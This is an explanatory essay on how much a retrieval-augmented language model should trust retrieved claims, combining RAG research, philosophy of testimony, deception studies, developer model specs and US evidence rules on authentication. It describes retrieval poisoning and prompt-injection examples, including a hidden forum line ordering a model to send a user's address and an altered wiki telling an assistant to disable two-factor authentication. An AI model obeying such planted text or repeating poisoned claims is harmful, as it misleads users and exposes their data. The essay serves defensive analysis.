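# How Much a Language Model Should Trust the Claims It Retrieves

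## What a retrieval system does with a claim it finds

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Most of what it can state as fact comes from training on a large body of writing that ends at some date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component also finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Assistants that search the web work this way, as do the question-answering tools that companies and public bodies build over their own archives.

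Retrieved documents are useful because they can be newer and more specific than anything in the model's training data. But the answer then depends partly on what other people have written, some of which is wrong. How much should a retrieved statement count, and what should make it count for more or less? Philosophers have long argued over how much people should trust what others tell them, and courts have written rules for their own version of the question.

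In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant whether the manufacturer has recalled their electric kettle. The search returns five pages. One bears the manufacturer's name and carries a notice recalling the kettle because the handle can come loose when it is full. Three are local news pages with identical text about the recall. The last is a forum post whose author calls the recall a hoax.

### From the question to the answer

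*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the method under its present name. Its document store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. For each question, a retriever selected a few passages (five or ten during training). A generator, which was a language model with 400 million parameters, then received the question and a passage as a single string of text and produced an answer.

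The picking is a matter of geometry. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, processes every passage in advance. When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector too. The similarity of question q and passage p is the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

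The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used and illustrates its advantage with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but a keyword search would have trouble finding that passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". The vector method can find it because training can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together as vectors. On a set of real Google queries, the vector method put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for keyword search.

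The basic method has hardly changed since. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that scores documents by cosine similarity to the query (the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors), selects the top k, and joins them to the query as input for the model. Systems vary more in what controls the search. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied two versions of an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. One version searched a fixed archive of expert-written articles. In the other, the model wrote its own web queries and chose which pages to draw on.

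All five kettle pages are about the same product and recall, so their vectors all lie near the question's. The forum post could well outrank the manufacturer's notice if it repeats the model number and the word "recall" often enough. The system then puts the text of all five pages into the model's input.

### What the ranking measures

That procedure does not measure whether a passage is true. Karpukhin and colleagues gave the encoders a question, one passage labeled "relevant" and several without that label, and trained the encoders to score the relevant passage higher than the rest. For three of their five datasets, the relevant passage was the best keyword match that contained the answer.

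The encoders probably learned little preference for true passages, even though those answers were correct. The passage encoder processes each passage by itself, before any question arrives, with nothing to check it against. A page that announces a kettle recall and a page that denies it have the same topic, and the score mostly reflects topic.

In the original design, relevance even takes the place that credibility ought to have. One of the two variants that Lewis and colleagues tested computes the probability of an answer by summing over the retrieved passages:

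p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor comes from the similarity score. Suppose two passages with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 support different answers, and the generator follows each one faithfully. The first passage's answer gets a probability of 0.7 because that passage matches the query more closely. Systems that paste all the passages into a single input have no such explicit weight, so any weighing happens inside the model.

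Song et al. (2026) point out in *CAR* that most retrieval methods still optimize for relevance. Their method ranks documents higher when they make the model's answer more stable. This is useful, but a clearly written falsehood could also make the answer more stable.

How much this matters depends on what is in the collection. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) assembled 120 health documents, including ten that they wrote to be misleading and similar to the test questions. Those ten made up about 8% of the collection but 32% of the top-five results when documents were ranked by similarity alone. Because the experiment used ten questions and purpose-built documents, it shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

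The Icelandic study is better evidence on the open web. The experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency and fit to the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound. Listing trusted domains in the model's instructions helped only a little, raising their share of the citations from 12% to 21%. The experts flagged sources in the curated archive far less often, and only for being out of date, but that archive dated from 2011–2013 and left many questions about 2026 unanswered. An institution can vet everything its system retrieves, but the system will then have nothing to retrieve for much of what people ask.

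### Testimony and uptake

*Testimony* here means a statement offered as true by someone else, in this case the text of a retrieved page. This is looser than the usual philosophical sense. Most accounts hold that a testifier must intend to communicate something, as Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains, and AI systems probably have no such intentions. Bell is concerned with AI as the speaker and proposes treating it, for the purpose of answering questions about reliance, as if it were a human testifier. The same device is handy when the model is on the receiving end, since some of the pages it retrieves will themselves be the work of machines. Whoever or whatever wrote the recall notice, the reader needs to know how likely such a notice is to be right. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a hearer needs independent grounds before believing testimony at all.)

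*Uptake* is the degree to which a retrieved claim changes the model's answer. An experimenter can measure it by changing only the documents. Lewis and colleagues did this using 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" twice, once with the 2016 version of Wikipedia and once with the 2018 version.

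| Wikipedia copy | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage because replacing the documents updates the system without retraining. It is an advantage, but it also means that whoever controls the documents largely controls the answers, and the mechanism works as well for a false page as for a current one. They concede that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual". On the set of Google queries, the system still got 11.8% right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so it was also using what it had learned in training.

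How much a model should trust a claim matters whether or not models have beliefs, because an answer that changes too much in response to a weak report misleads the person who asked. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which lets the discussion continue without settling whether models believe anything. There is also evidence that attributing beliefs to models helps predict their responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For highly capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, put the held-back responses in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models fitted the pattern much less well, and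 every case involved a yes-or-no unknown. For strong models on such questions, it is fair to speak of a *credence*, the probability a model gives to a claim.

### Obeying a page and believing it

A retrieved page can do harm in two ways. The model may obey an instruction on the page, such as a hidden line in the forum post with a command to send the user's address somewhere. It may also believe a false statement and repeat it to the user, for instance that the manufacturer never issued a recall.

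Developers have a clear rule for instructions that a model retrieves. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, directs them to treat instructions in search results and documents as information they have no duty to act on. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes much the same rule from an early version of OpenAI's published guidelines. The rule can have almost no exceptions because a stranger's web page has no authority over the assistant.

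No such rule is available for statements. A model would gain nothing by searching if it disbelieved every page, but pages can contradict each other, so believing them all would mean telling the kettle's owner both that the recall is real and that it is a hoax. The Constitution sensibly calls for "appropriate skepticism" toward unreliable websites, but it doesn't specify how to recognize such a site or how much skepticism is appropriate. Those two questions are the subject here. Defences against hidden instructions are a separate field.

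A model can refuse every instruction in retrieved text and still repeat a lie. Einarsson and colleagues describe how a journalist posted a made-up story on a personal website, and in less than a day widely used assistants were repeating it as true. Planting false text to change a system's answers is called *poisoning*. Some sentences contain both an instruction and a claim. For example, "Ignore the news reports, they are fakes" tells the model to disregard other sources and claims that they are fake. The model should disregard the instruction and weigh the claim.

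### How far one report should move a credence

Probability theory has a standard answer to how much a report should count, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If a claim has a probability of 75%, the odds on it are 3 to 1. Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the manufacturer recalled the kettle, and suppose a notice like the one it found is nine times as likely to turn up if there was a recall as if there was none. The odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the credence is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

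How far the credence moves depends only on the ratio between how often such evidence appears when the claim is true and how often it appears when the claim is false. If such a notice turns up for 90% of recalled kettles and 10% of the others, the credence ends up at 90%, the same as if the figures were 9% and 1%. A page that is equally likely to exist whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1 and should leave the credence unchanged, however well it matches the question. A ratio below 1 lowers the credence, as the forum post should if people write such posts more often about false recalls than about real ones.

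The rule does not use the similarity score. A cosine similarity of 0.9 is not a 90% probability, and no formula converts it into a likelihood ratio. The numbers the rule needs have to come from somewhere other than ordinary retrieval. The starting odds above were chosen for convenience. Manufacturers recall few kettles, so the true starting odds should be lower, though perhaps by less when someone has a reason to ask.

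### What each kettle page leaves open

The value of the manufacturer's page as evidence depends on whether the manufacturer published it. Anyone can put a company's name and logo on a website, so the ratio of 9 is a guess about both how often such pages are genuine and how often genuine ones are right. If the page is genuine, the next question is why a company's announcement of a fault in its own product should count as evidence.

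The three news pages may amount to only one report, because their identical wording suggests a shared text, perhaps from a news agency or a press release. They would count as three reports if each newsroom had telephoned the manufacturer. The shared text could also derive from the page with the manufacturer's name on it. In that case the news pages add little or nothing to that page, and if it is a forgery, they have copied the forgery. A simple count of pages would still favor the recall by four to one.

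The forum post comes from a stranger with no known record, so it matters whether an unknown source deserves any belief by default. The poster calls the recall a hoax, which both denies it and accuses the other sources. That makes the post a potential *defeater*, a reason to stop believing a report, either because the report is false or because its source is untrustworthy. An accusation without support is easy to make, but a link to a denial on a site that the manufacturer demonstrably runs would be stronger evidence.

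What the model learned in training is also evidence. It may include nothing about a recall, which is expected if the notice is from last week but a little suspicious if the notice is five years old and the kettle is popular.

The assistant still has to decide how to answer the owner. It could state as fact that the manufacturer recalled the kettle, report that it found a recall notice on a page under the manufacturer's name, or say that it found conflicting accounts and could not confirm either. The same five pages might justify one of these answers but not another.

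## Whether an unknown source deserves belief by default

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) uses two cases to separate the main theories of testimony. In the first, someone hears that the main road is closed from an old friend who is honest and usually right about such things. In the second, they hear it from a new neighbor they know nothing about. Almost everyone agrees that the hearer may believe the friend, but there is disagreement about the neighbor. Most pages that a search returns are unknown sources like the neighbor, including the forum post about the kettle.

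*Reductionists* think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, so in their view the hearer isn't justified in believing the neighbor. Their name comes from their claim that the authority of testimony reduces to that of perception, memory and inference. *Anti-reductionists* think the hearer may believe the neighbor unless there is a defeater. Both camps accept that a defeater removes the justification, so they disagree only about what to do when the hearer has no evidence about the source.

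### Trust that rests on experience

David Hume gave reductionism its classic statement in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that people cannot work out by reasoning alone that a report matches a fact, just as they cannot work out that a given cause has a given effect. They have to learn both from experience, and they trust reports because they have observed the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses".

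DuVall takes the standard reading from the philosopher James Van Cleve. On this reading, the hearer must have grounds for believing both that the source really made the statement and that most of what the source says is true. On the web, even the first belief takes work to justify, as with the page under the kettle manufacturer's name.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady asked whose observations Hume had in mind. If Hume meant the observations of all humanity, each person knows about nearly all of them from other people's reports, and his argument is circular. If he meant each person's own observations, there are far too few to support his argument. Most people have never traced the circulation of the blood or surveyed a coastline, yet they believe what they have read about both.

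This is an even bigger problem for a language model. Its training data consists largely of things people wrote, so when it compares a page with what it learned in training, it is mostly comparing testimony with older testimony. It has a few independent checks, such as running a program or redoing a sum. Its developers can go further by taking questions with well-established answers and counting how often pages of a certain kind give the right answer. That gives the developers, but not the model, roughly the experience Hume asked for.

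Coady also argued that testimony could not have turned out to be worthless. If a community's reports had no connection with the facts, its members would say "there is a tree" as often in empty fields as in forests. A visitor could never learn what their word for "tree" meant, and would have no reason to think they were making reports at all. A shared language therefore requires some agreement between reports and facts, and we can know this without surveying how often reports are true.

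I find no gap in that argument that would help a liar across a whole language, but it gives little help with kettles.

Coady's argument guarantees that some of what people say is true, but not that any of what they say on a particular topic is. People could lie any amount about product recalls and their words would still keep their meanings, as long as they used "kettle" and "recall" in the ordinary way the rest of the time.

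### Trust as a starting point

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that trust comes before experience. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he described two complementary natural dispositions: a tendency to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a tendency to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He argued that if trust came from experience, small children would have the least of it, but they have the most and lose some as they encounter deceit. He added that without the principle of credulity, most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what they hear.

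Even if this account of the psychology is right, the trust may not be justified. A child's credulity works well because the adults around the child mostly mean well. Credulity is safe when speakers are truthful, but someone paid to post false reviews has suppressed whatever natural inclination they had to tell the truth.

Tyler Burge offered a justification that doesn't depend on human nature. According to the Acceptance Principle in his paper "Content Preservation" (1993), a person is entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source and that one function of reason is to present truths, so we may presume the message is true. A person has this entitlement even if they could never state the argument for it.

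Burge knew that rational people lie. He regarded lying as a disruption of reason's normal function, usually by some special interest, and concluded that a hearer need not rule out lying in advance. But lying is often a rational way to get what one wants, and a message can be clear whatever its author's interests are.

Machine-written text weakens the other step, the inference that a person considered an intelligible claim and put it forward as true, because software can now produce fluent pages at almost no cost. DuVall argues that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but does not qualify as an ordinary testifier under reductionist, anti-reductionist or mixed theories. If DuVall is right, machine-written pages don't deserve belief by default, and a reader often can't tell which pages those are.

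### Fricker's demand for monitoring

Elizabeth Fricker thinks default trust leads to gullibility. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), which DuVall summarizes, she argues that "a hearer should always engage in some assessment of the speaker for trustworthiness". A speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if they are sincere and competent on the matter. To judge that, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker made the statement. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, ill, mistaken or right. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation implies that she is sincere and competent.

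Fricker's local reductionism requires a hearer to show that this speaker is trustworthy this time, not that testimony in general is reliable, and an adult may use knowledge gained from other people to do so. This avoids most of Coady's circularity objection. The forum post would probably fail her test, because its author could be a joker, a crank, a confused customer or someone with inside knowledge, and nothing in the post favors one of these possibilities over the rest.

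Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied in "Monitoring and Anti-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony" (2006) that default trust already involves monitoring. The default holds only when there are no defeaters, and a hearer who would miss a defeater if there were one has no right to rely on the default, so gullible people fail the anti-reductionist's standard too. A responsible hearer stays alert for signs of dishonesty or error, perhaps unconsciously.

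The reply narrows the dispute to cases in which monitoring finds no evidence for or against the speaker. Fricker requires the assessment to favor the speaker, whereas Goldberg and Henderson think it is enough that a competent check found no problem. A tidy page by an unknown author is often such a case.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean check supports a page. If a checker raises an alarm on 80% of false pages and 10% of true ones, a true page is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely as a false one to pass without an alarm. Passing is then a positive reason of the sort Fricker wanted. If the checker raises an alarm on 10% of both, the ratio is 1 and a clean check is no evidence that the page is true. The disagreement over default belief matters much less once someone has measured the checker's alarm rates.

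### What the speaker contributes

Jennifer Lackey thinks each camp is partly right. In "It Takes Two to Tango" (2006) she imagines a man who sees an alien drop what appears to be a diary in English. It records that tigers have eaten some people on the alien's planet. The man knows nothing about these aliens, including whether they write diaries as humans do or use the words in the same way. Lackey argues that it would be irrational for him simply to believe the diary, even if it is accurate, so default trust is too permissive.

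Lackey has another case against reductionism. A man has excellent reasons to trust a friend, who wrongly assures him that an acquaintance is reliable about birds. The acquaintance then tells him something about birds that happens to be true. The man has good reasons to believe it, but he doesn't gain knowledge because the speaker is unreliable. Lackey concludes that for a hearer to gain knowledge, the speaker's statement must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reasons for accepting it. These reasons can be modest and can concern a kind of speaker, report or setting. For example, experience supports different expectations of a stranger giving directions and a stranger selling a watch.

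Critics point out that small children learn from their parents without having reasons to trust them. Lackey answers that a child too young to have reasons for trust is also too young to recognize reasons for doubt, so the anti-reductionist has the same difficulty.

Lackey's alien diary closely resembles a passage that reaches a model without its author, date or address. A system that passes those details along gives the model a basis for forming positive reasons to believe the passage. The model can't control the other half of Lackey's requirement, the reliability of the source, so it can treat a page sensibly and still pass on a falsehood.

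In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. He holds that this assurance is itself a reason to believe the speaker, and that it entitles the hearer to complain if the statement proves false. He therefore objects to treating a person's word as evidence in the way that a footprint is evidence. Bell notes that philosophers often regard trust as an interpersonal attitude that goes beyond reliance, and Moran's view explains what the extra element might be.

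Lackey objects that an eavesdropper hears the same words as the intended listener and seems to have just as good a reason to believe them, although the speaker promised the eavesdropper nothing.

A model that retrieves the recall notice is more like a person reading a letter aloud to its addressee than like an eavesdropper. If the notice is genuine, the manufacturer is addressing kettle owners, including the user, who can hold the manufacturer to its assurance even when the assurance arrives through the assistant. An internal memo that turns up in a search is different, because its author gave an assurance only to colleagues. The strangest case is a page written to fool retrieval systems, because its author intends the model to read it but does not intend to answer for what it contains.

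Even someone who rejects Moran's theory can accept part of it. A named company that would face lawsuits over a false notice has much more reason to be careful than an anonymous poster. That difference should affect the likelihood ratio, whoever the intended reader was.

### When an adversary helps choose the pages

Suppose that 95% of the pages on a topic are honest and, for simplicity, that honest pages are right and the others are wrong. A system that accepts every page it retrieves will be right 95% of the time. If an attacker targets the query so that only 40% of the retrieved pages are honest, the same policy will be right 40% of the time.

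The attacker doesn't have to change much of the web to do this. Take 1,000 pages, of which 950 are honest and 50 planted. If a search returns 20 of the honest pages and 30 of the planted ones, 40% of the results are honest. In odds,

odds of honesty among results = odds of honesty in the collection × (chance of retrieving an honest page ÷ chance of retrieving a planted page)

The odds that a page is honest are 19 to 1 in the collection and 2 to 3 among the results, so a planted page must be 28.5 times as likely as an honest one to appear in the results. In the small health collection that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon built, the misleading documents were about five times as likely as the others to reach the top five, a ratio that would lower the share of honest pages only from 95% to about 79%.

 

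Obscure questions are easier to target with planted pages. If only two honest pages about a rare kettle exist, three planted ones reduce the honest share of the results to 40%.

On a yes-or-no question, a report from an unknown page has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in the ordinary case and 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, in the attacked case. A model that starts from even odds should therefore give the page's answer a 95% chance of being true in the ordinary case and a 40% chance in the attacked case.

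The arguments of Reid, Coady and Burge concern testimony in general. Applying them to a particular page assumes that how the page reached the reader is unrelated to whether it was written honestly. A tourist who picks a passer-by and asks the way can expect an honest answer, but should be warier of a stranger who walks up and offers to help with the ticket machine. Retrieving a planted page is more like the second case, even though the model chooses the query and the system chooses the results, because whoever planted the page arranged for it to be picked.

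Anti-reductionists can reply that evidence of an attack is a defeater, so under their theory the hearer should already stop trusting. That is correct, but it helps only if the system has such evidence, and attackers don't disclose which queries they have targeted. Distrusting every page to be safe would discard a lot of true information on the many topics that nobody has attacked.

### How well people detect lies

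If Fricker is right, hearers need to be reasonably good at spotting untrustworthy speakers. In "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. Without special aids or training, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

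Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine pointed out in 2001 that overall accuracy depends on the mixture of truths and lies:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

Putting Bond and DePaulo's averages into this formula gives a rough idea of how well human-level monitoring would work on the retrieved pages above. This is only an illustration, since the judges assessed people, not websites.

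| Policy | 95% of pages honest | 40% of pages honest |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every page | 95% right | 40% right |
| Believe a page only if it seems honest, and otherwise take its claim to be false | 60% right | 53% right |
| Take every page's claim to be false | 5% right | 60% right |

Monitoring at this level of accuracy causes many errors when most pages are honest, and when most are not, it causes more errors than disbelieving every page. A verdict of "seems honest" has a likelihood ratio of 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15, so it would raise a credence of 40% to only about 43%.

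Levine's truth-default theory, set out in a 2014 paper and the book *Duped* (2019), explains why people get by anyway. They believe others by default, often without considering that they might be lying, and this works because most people are honest most of the time. In a survey of 1,000 American adults by Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster (2010), about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, and roughly 5% told about half of all the lies. People become suspicious in response to triggers such as an obvious motive to deceive, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. They usually uncover lies later, through outside evidence or a confession, and seldom from the liar's manner.

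Kourken Michaelian used findings like these against Fricker in "In Defence of Gullibility" (2010). He argued that if justified belief required reliable detection of dishonesty, people could justifiably believe very little of what others tell them, so the requirement must be wrong. The findings are strong evidence against judging honesty by a speaker's manner, but much weaker evidence against checking motives, consistency and outside facts, because most of the experiments gave the judges little chance to do so. A model reading a web page can't observe a speaker's manner, but it can look up a second source in seconds.

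Levine's defense of the default applies less well to retrieved text. It depends on people encountering few liars, which holds in conversation because one person can talk to only so many others. A liar with a text generator can publish thousands of pages, so deceptive pages may become common even if few authors are dishonest.

### The rules developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the instructions a model may receive and puts tool outputs, which include retrieved pages, at the bottom, under "No Authority". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the ranking as "fundamentally unchanged" in the version published on October 29, 2026. The ranking governs obedience rather than belief, so it doesn't match any theory of testimony. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, sounded more like reductionism because it told models to assume that tool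 outputs contain "untrusted data", but it too dealt only with instructions.

OpenAI's views on belief are easier to find in its worked examples. In one from the 2025 version, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that an IT department would be unlikely to ask for this, warn that someone may have compromised the page, and check with the user before acting. This is very close to Goldberg and Henderson's position, since the assistant takes the wiki at face value until it finds a defeater in the content. A more careful attacker would make less conspicuous changes, which the assistant might not notice.

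The 2025 rules for tool calls are closer to Fricker's view, since the assistant should assess both the tool and the site or party at the other end, even when the tool is reputable. But that rule protects users from sending data to the wrong place, and a model could follow it and still believe everything it reads.

The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on using memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) quotes its central rule in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, which is that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated or misread information. This rule is stricter than Burge's view that a hearer may accept an intelligible statement without further reason, although the rule is partly about relevance and privacy. In one new example, an agent pays bills automatically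 but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. This fits Levine's pattern of trust until a trigger, and the trigger is well chosen because changed bank details are common in invoice fraud.

Anthropic sets the default by the kind of source. Its constitution calls for skepticism toward unreliable websites but allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. Trusting the tool unless there is clear evidence against it is anti-reductionist, but "well-established" refers to a track record, which is a reductionist reason for trust. The combination most resembles Lackey's view, with modest positive reasons attached to kinds of sources.

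Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap may have widened. The two companies differ less on retrieved claims, because both leave much to the model's judgment. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the latest revision is partly meant to help models judge well in situations their instructions don't address. An unfamiliar page that makes a plausible claim and has nothing odd about it is one of those situations. The examples of the wiki and the bank details both include a warning sign, and Anthropic's examples are a tool with a good record and a website with a bad one, so none of them covers this case.

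## Establishing who published a page

A kettle manufacturer's own recall notice is good evidence, because the company knows its products and has little reason to invent a fault in one. Neither reason applies if the page is a forgery. *Authentication* means showing that an item comes from its supposed source. It does not show that the item is true, and a credence has to take account of both questions:

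P(claim is true, given the page) = g × r + (1 − g) × s

Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true if the page is genuine and a 10% chance if the page is fake. The second figure isn't zero because a swindler may copy a real recall notice and change only the telephone number. If the page has a 60% chance of being genuine, the credence in the claim is about 63%. If better checks raise the chance that the page is genuine to 99%, the credence rises to about 97%. Further checks on the publisher can't raise it past 98%, because a genuine company can still be wrong.

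### The threshold in American courts

US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires only that whoever offers an item produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what they claim. Under Rule 104(b), as the Supreme Court read it in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the necessary fact more likely than not. The jury then decides whether the item is genuine, so a judge may have to admit a letter that he or she thinks is probably forged.

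Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most other questions of admissibility, and the party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely than not. Judge Jesse Furman notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that some courts have confused the two standards. His committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, wants to add the stricter standard to the text of 104(a), except where another rule provides otherwise, as 901(a) does.

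The low bar is sensible in a courtroom because the other side can then produce contrary evidence and cross-examine witnesses before the jury weighs it all. A retrieval system may have no such second stage. If a filter passes every page that could be genuine, and the model then treats those pages as genuine, the system never weighs how likely they are to be genuine. It would be better to keep g as a number and let it affect the answer.

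### Ways to authenticate a web page

Rule 901(b) gives examples of sufficient evidence. A witness with knowledge, such as the employee who posted the recall notice, can identify it. A party can also point to distinctive characteristics, including a document's appearance and contents, considered together with the circumstances. For the output of a process or system, a party can describe the process and show that it "produces an accurate result".

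Rule 902 lists items, including newspapers, that need no outside evidence of authenticity. The drafters explained in 1972 that newspapers were very unlikely to be forged. That explanation is much less convincing today, at least for anything on a screen, and Furman's committee now names newspapers and other publications as the most obvious self-authenticating items that AI fakes put at risk.

Two rules added in 2017 suit electronic evidence better. Under 902(13), a qualified person can certify that a record came from a process that produces accurate results. Under 902(14), they can certify a copy of a file by comparing *hashes*, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The note to 902(13) gives the example of a plaintiff who sues over a defamatory web page and offers a certificate describing how someone retrieved it. Even if the certificate proves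 that the printout matches the page, the defendant can still object that someone else posted the statement.

### What ties a profile to a person

That objection succeeded in *United States v. Vayner* (2014). Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of supplying a forged birth certificate. To connect him with the Gmail address that sent it, they offered a printout of a profile on VK, a Russian social network. The profile had his photograph, a version of his name, details of his work and a Skype name that matched the first part of the Gmail address. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had no evidence that Zhyltsou had created the page or was responsible for its contents. Other people knew the same facts, and some may have had reason to make a profile in his name. The judges compared the page to a flyer found in the street that purports to be someone's work.

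Nobody doubted that the page came from VK.

State courts had already reached different results on similar facts. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), Maryland prosecutors offered a MySpace page to show that a murder defendant's girlfriend had threatened a witness. The page listed her birth date and home town, showed a photograph of the couple, and included the warning "snitches get stitches". Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial because someone else could have made the page. It suggested verifying authorship by asking the supposed author, searching her computer, or getting information from MySpace. The girlfriend had testified at the trial, but the prosecutors never asked her whether the page was hers.

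In *Tienda v. State* (2012), the highest criminal court in Texas accepted MySpace profiles as the defendant's. The profiles included photographs of him, his nickname, and email addresses resembling his name. They also contained references to the victim's death and to music played at the funeral, and complaints about an electronic ankle monitor like the one the defendant had to wear. Prosecutors had obtained the subscriber records from MySpace. The judges admitted that an elaborate conspiracy could have produced all this, but thought the jury was entitled to reject that explanation.

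The outcomes differed partly because the courts applied different standards. Maryland's court seemed to want other authors ruled out, then moved in *Sublet v. State* (2015) to asking what a reasonable juror could find. But the Texas evidence was also much better. A detail supports authorship to the extent that the supposed author is more likely than an impostor to have produced it. An acquaintance impersonating someone will include that person's name and birth date, as the real person would, so those details have a likelihood ratio near 1. The repeated complaints about an ankle monitor in the Texas case are stronger evidence because an impostor is much less likely to write them.

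By this test, a logo, a product photograph or a model number on the kettle page is almost no evidence of who published it. Even a recall number that matches a regulator's database wouldn't show who made the page. But it would be good evidence that the recall is real, which may be most of what the owner cares about.

### Accuracy inside an authentication rule

Rule 901(b)(9), the provision on processes and systems, is an awkward fit because it asks for accuracy in a rule about origin. Proving that a printout came from a particular blood-pressure monitor does not prove that the monitor measures blood pressure correctly. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* includes the complaint that the federal rules use "accurate" in one place and "reliable" in another, and that neither matches scientific usage. To a scientist, a reliable instrument gives consistent results, which may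 be consistently wrong. (Here, reliability means the probability of being right.)

The question became urgent when Furman's committee considered evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a facial-recognition match reported by an employee who merely "pressed the button". An expert who relied on that match would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data, sound methods and proper application, but the employee might not have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) presents Jeffrey Bellin's starker example that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

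Proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standards to such output. Under the committee's draft note, output that meets the reliability standard automatically meets 901(b)(9), but meeting 901(b)(9) is not enough to get it admitted. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee did not intend courts to evaluate AI-generated evidence under 901(b)(9), which would remain for simple devices such as electric scales.

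Public comments on Rule 707 were mixed, and many people thought its original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed on a narrower draft but decided not to publish it until technology experts had examined it in the fall. Furman reported that decision to the parent committee for its June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years.

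A retrieval system faces the same problem when it finds a page of AI-written product advice. Even with proof that a particular chatbot generated the text, the advice could still be wrong.

### Who has to prove that an item is fake

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes, which are fabrications that AI makes hard to detect. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence sufficient to support that finding. If they do, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognizes the item would not ordinarily be enough to meet that burden, because a good fake could have fooled the witness too.

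The forum post about the kettle would fail at the first step. If unsupported accusations shifted the burden of proof, anyone could get a genuine notice disregarded by posting an accusation against it.

However, a retrieval system shouldn't copy the rest of the procedure. Courts put the first burden on the challenger partly to spare the other side the expense of proving every recording genuine, but checking a domain takes almost no computation. A search also has no opposing party with a reason to raise a challenge, so a system that waits for a challenge will seldom check anything.

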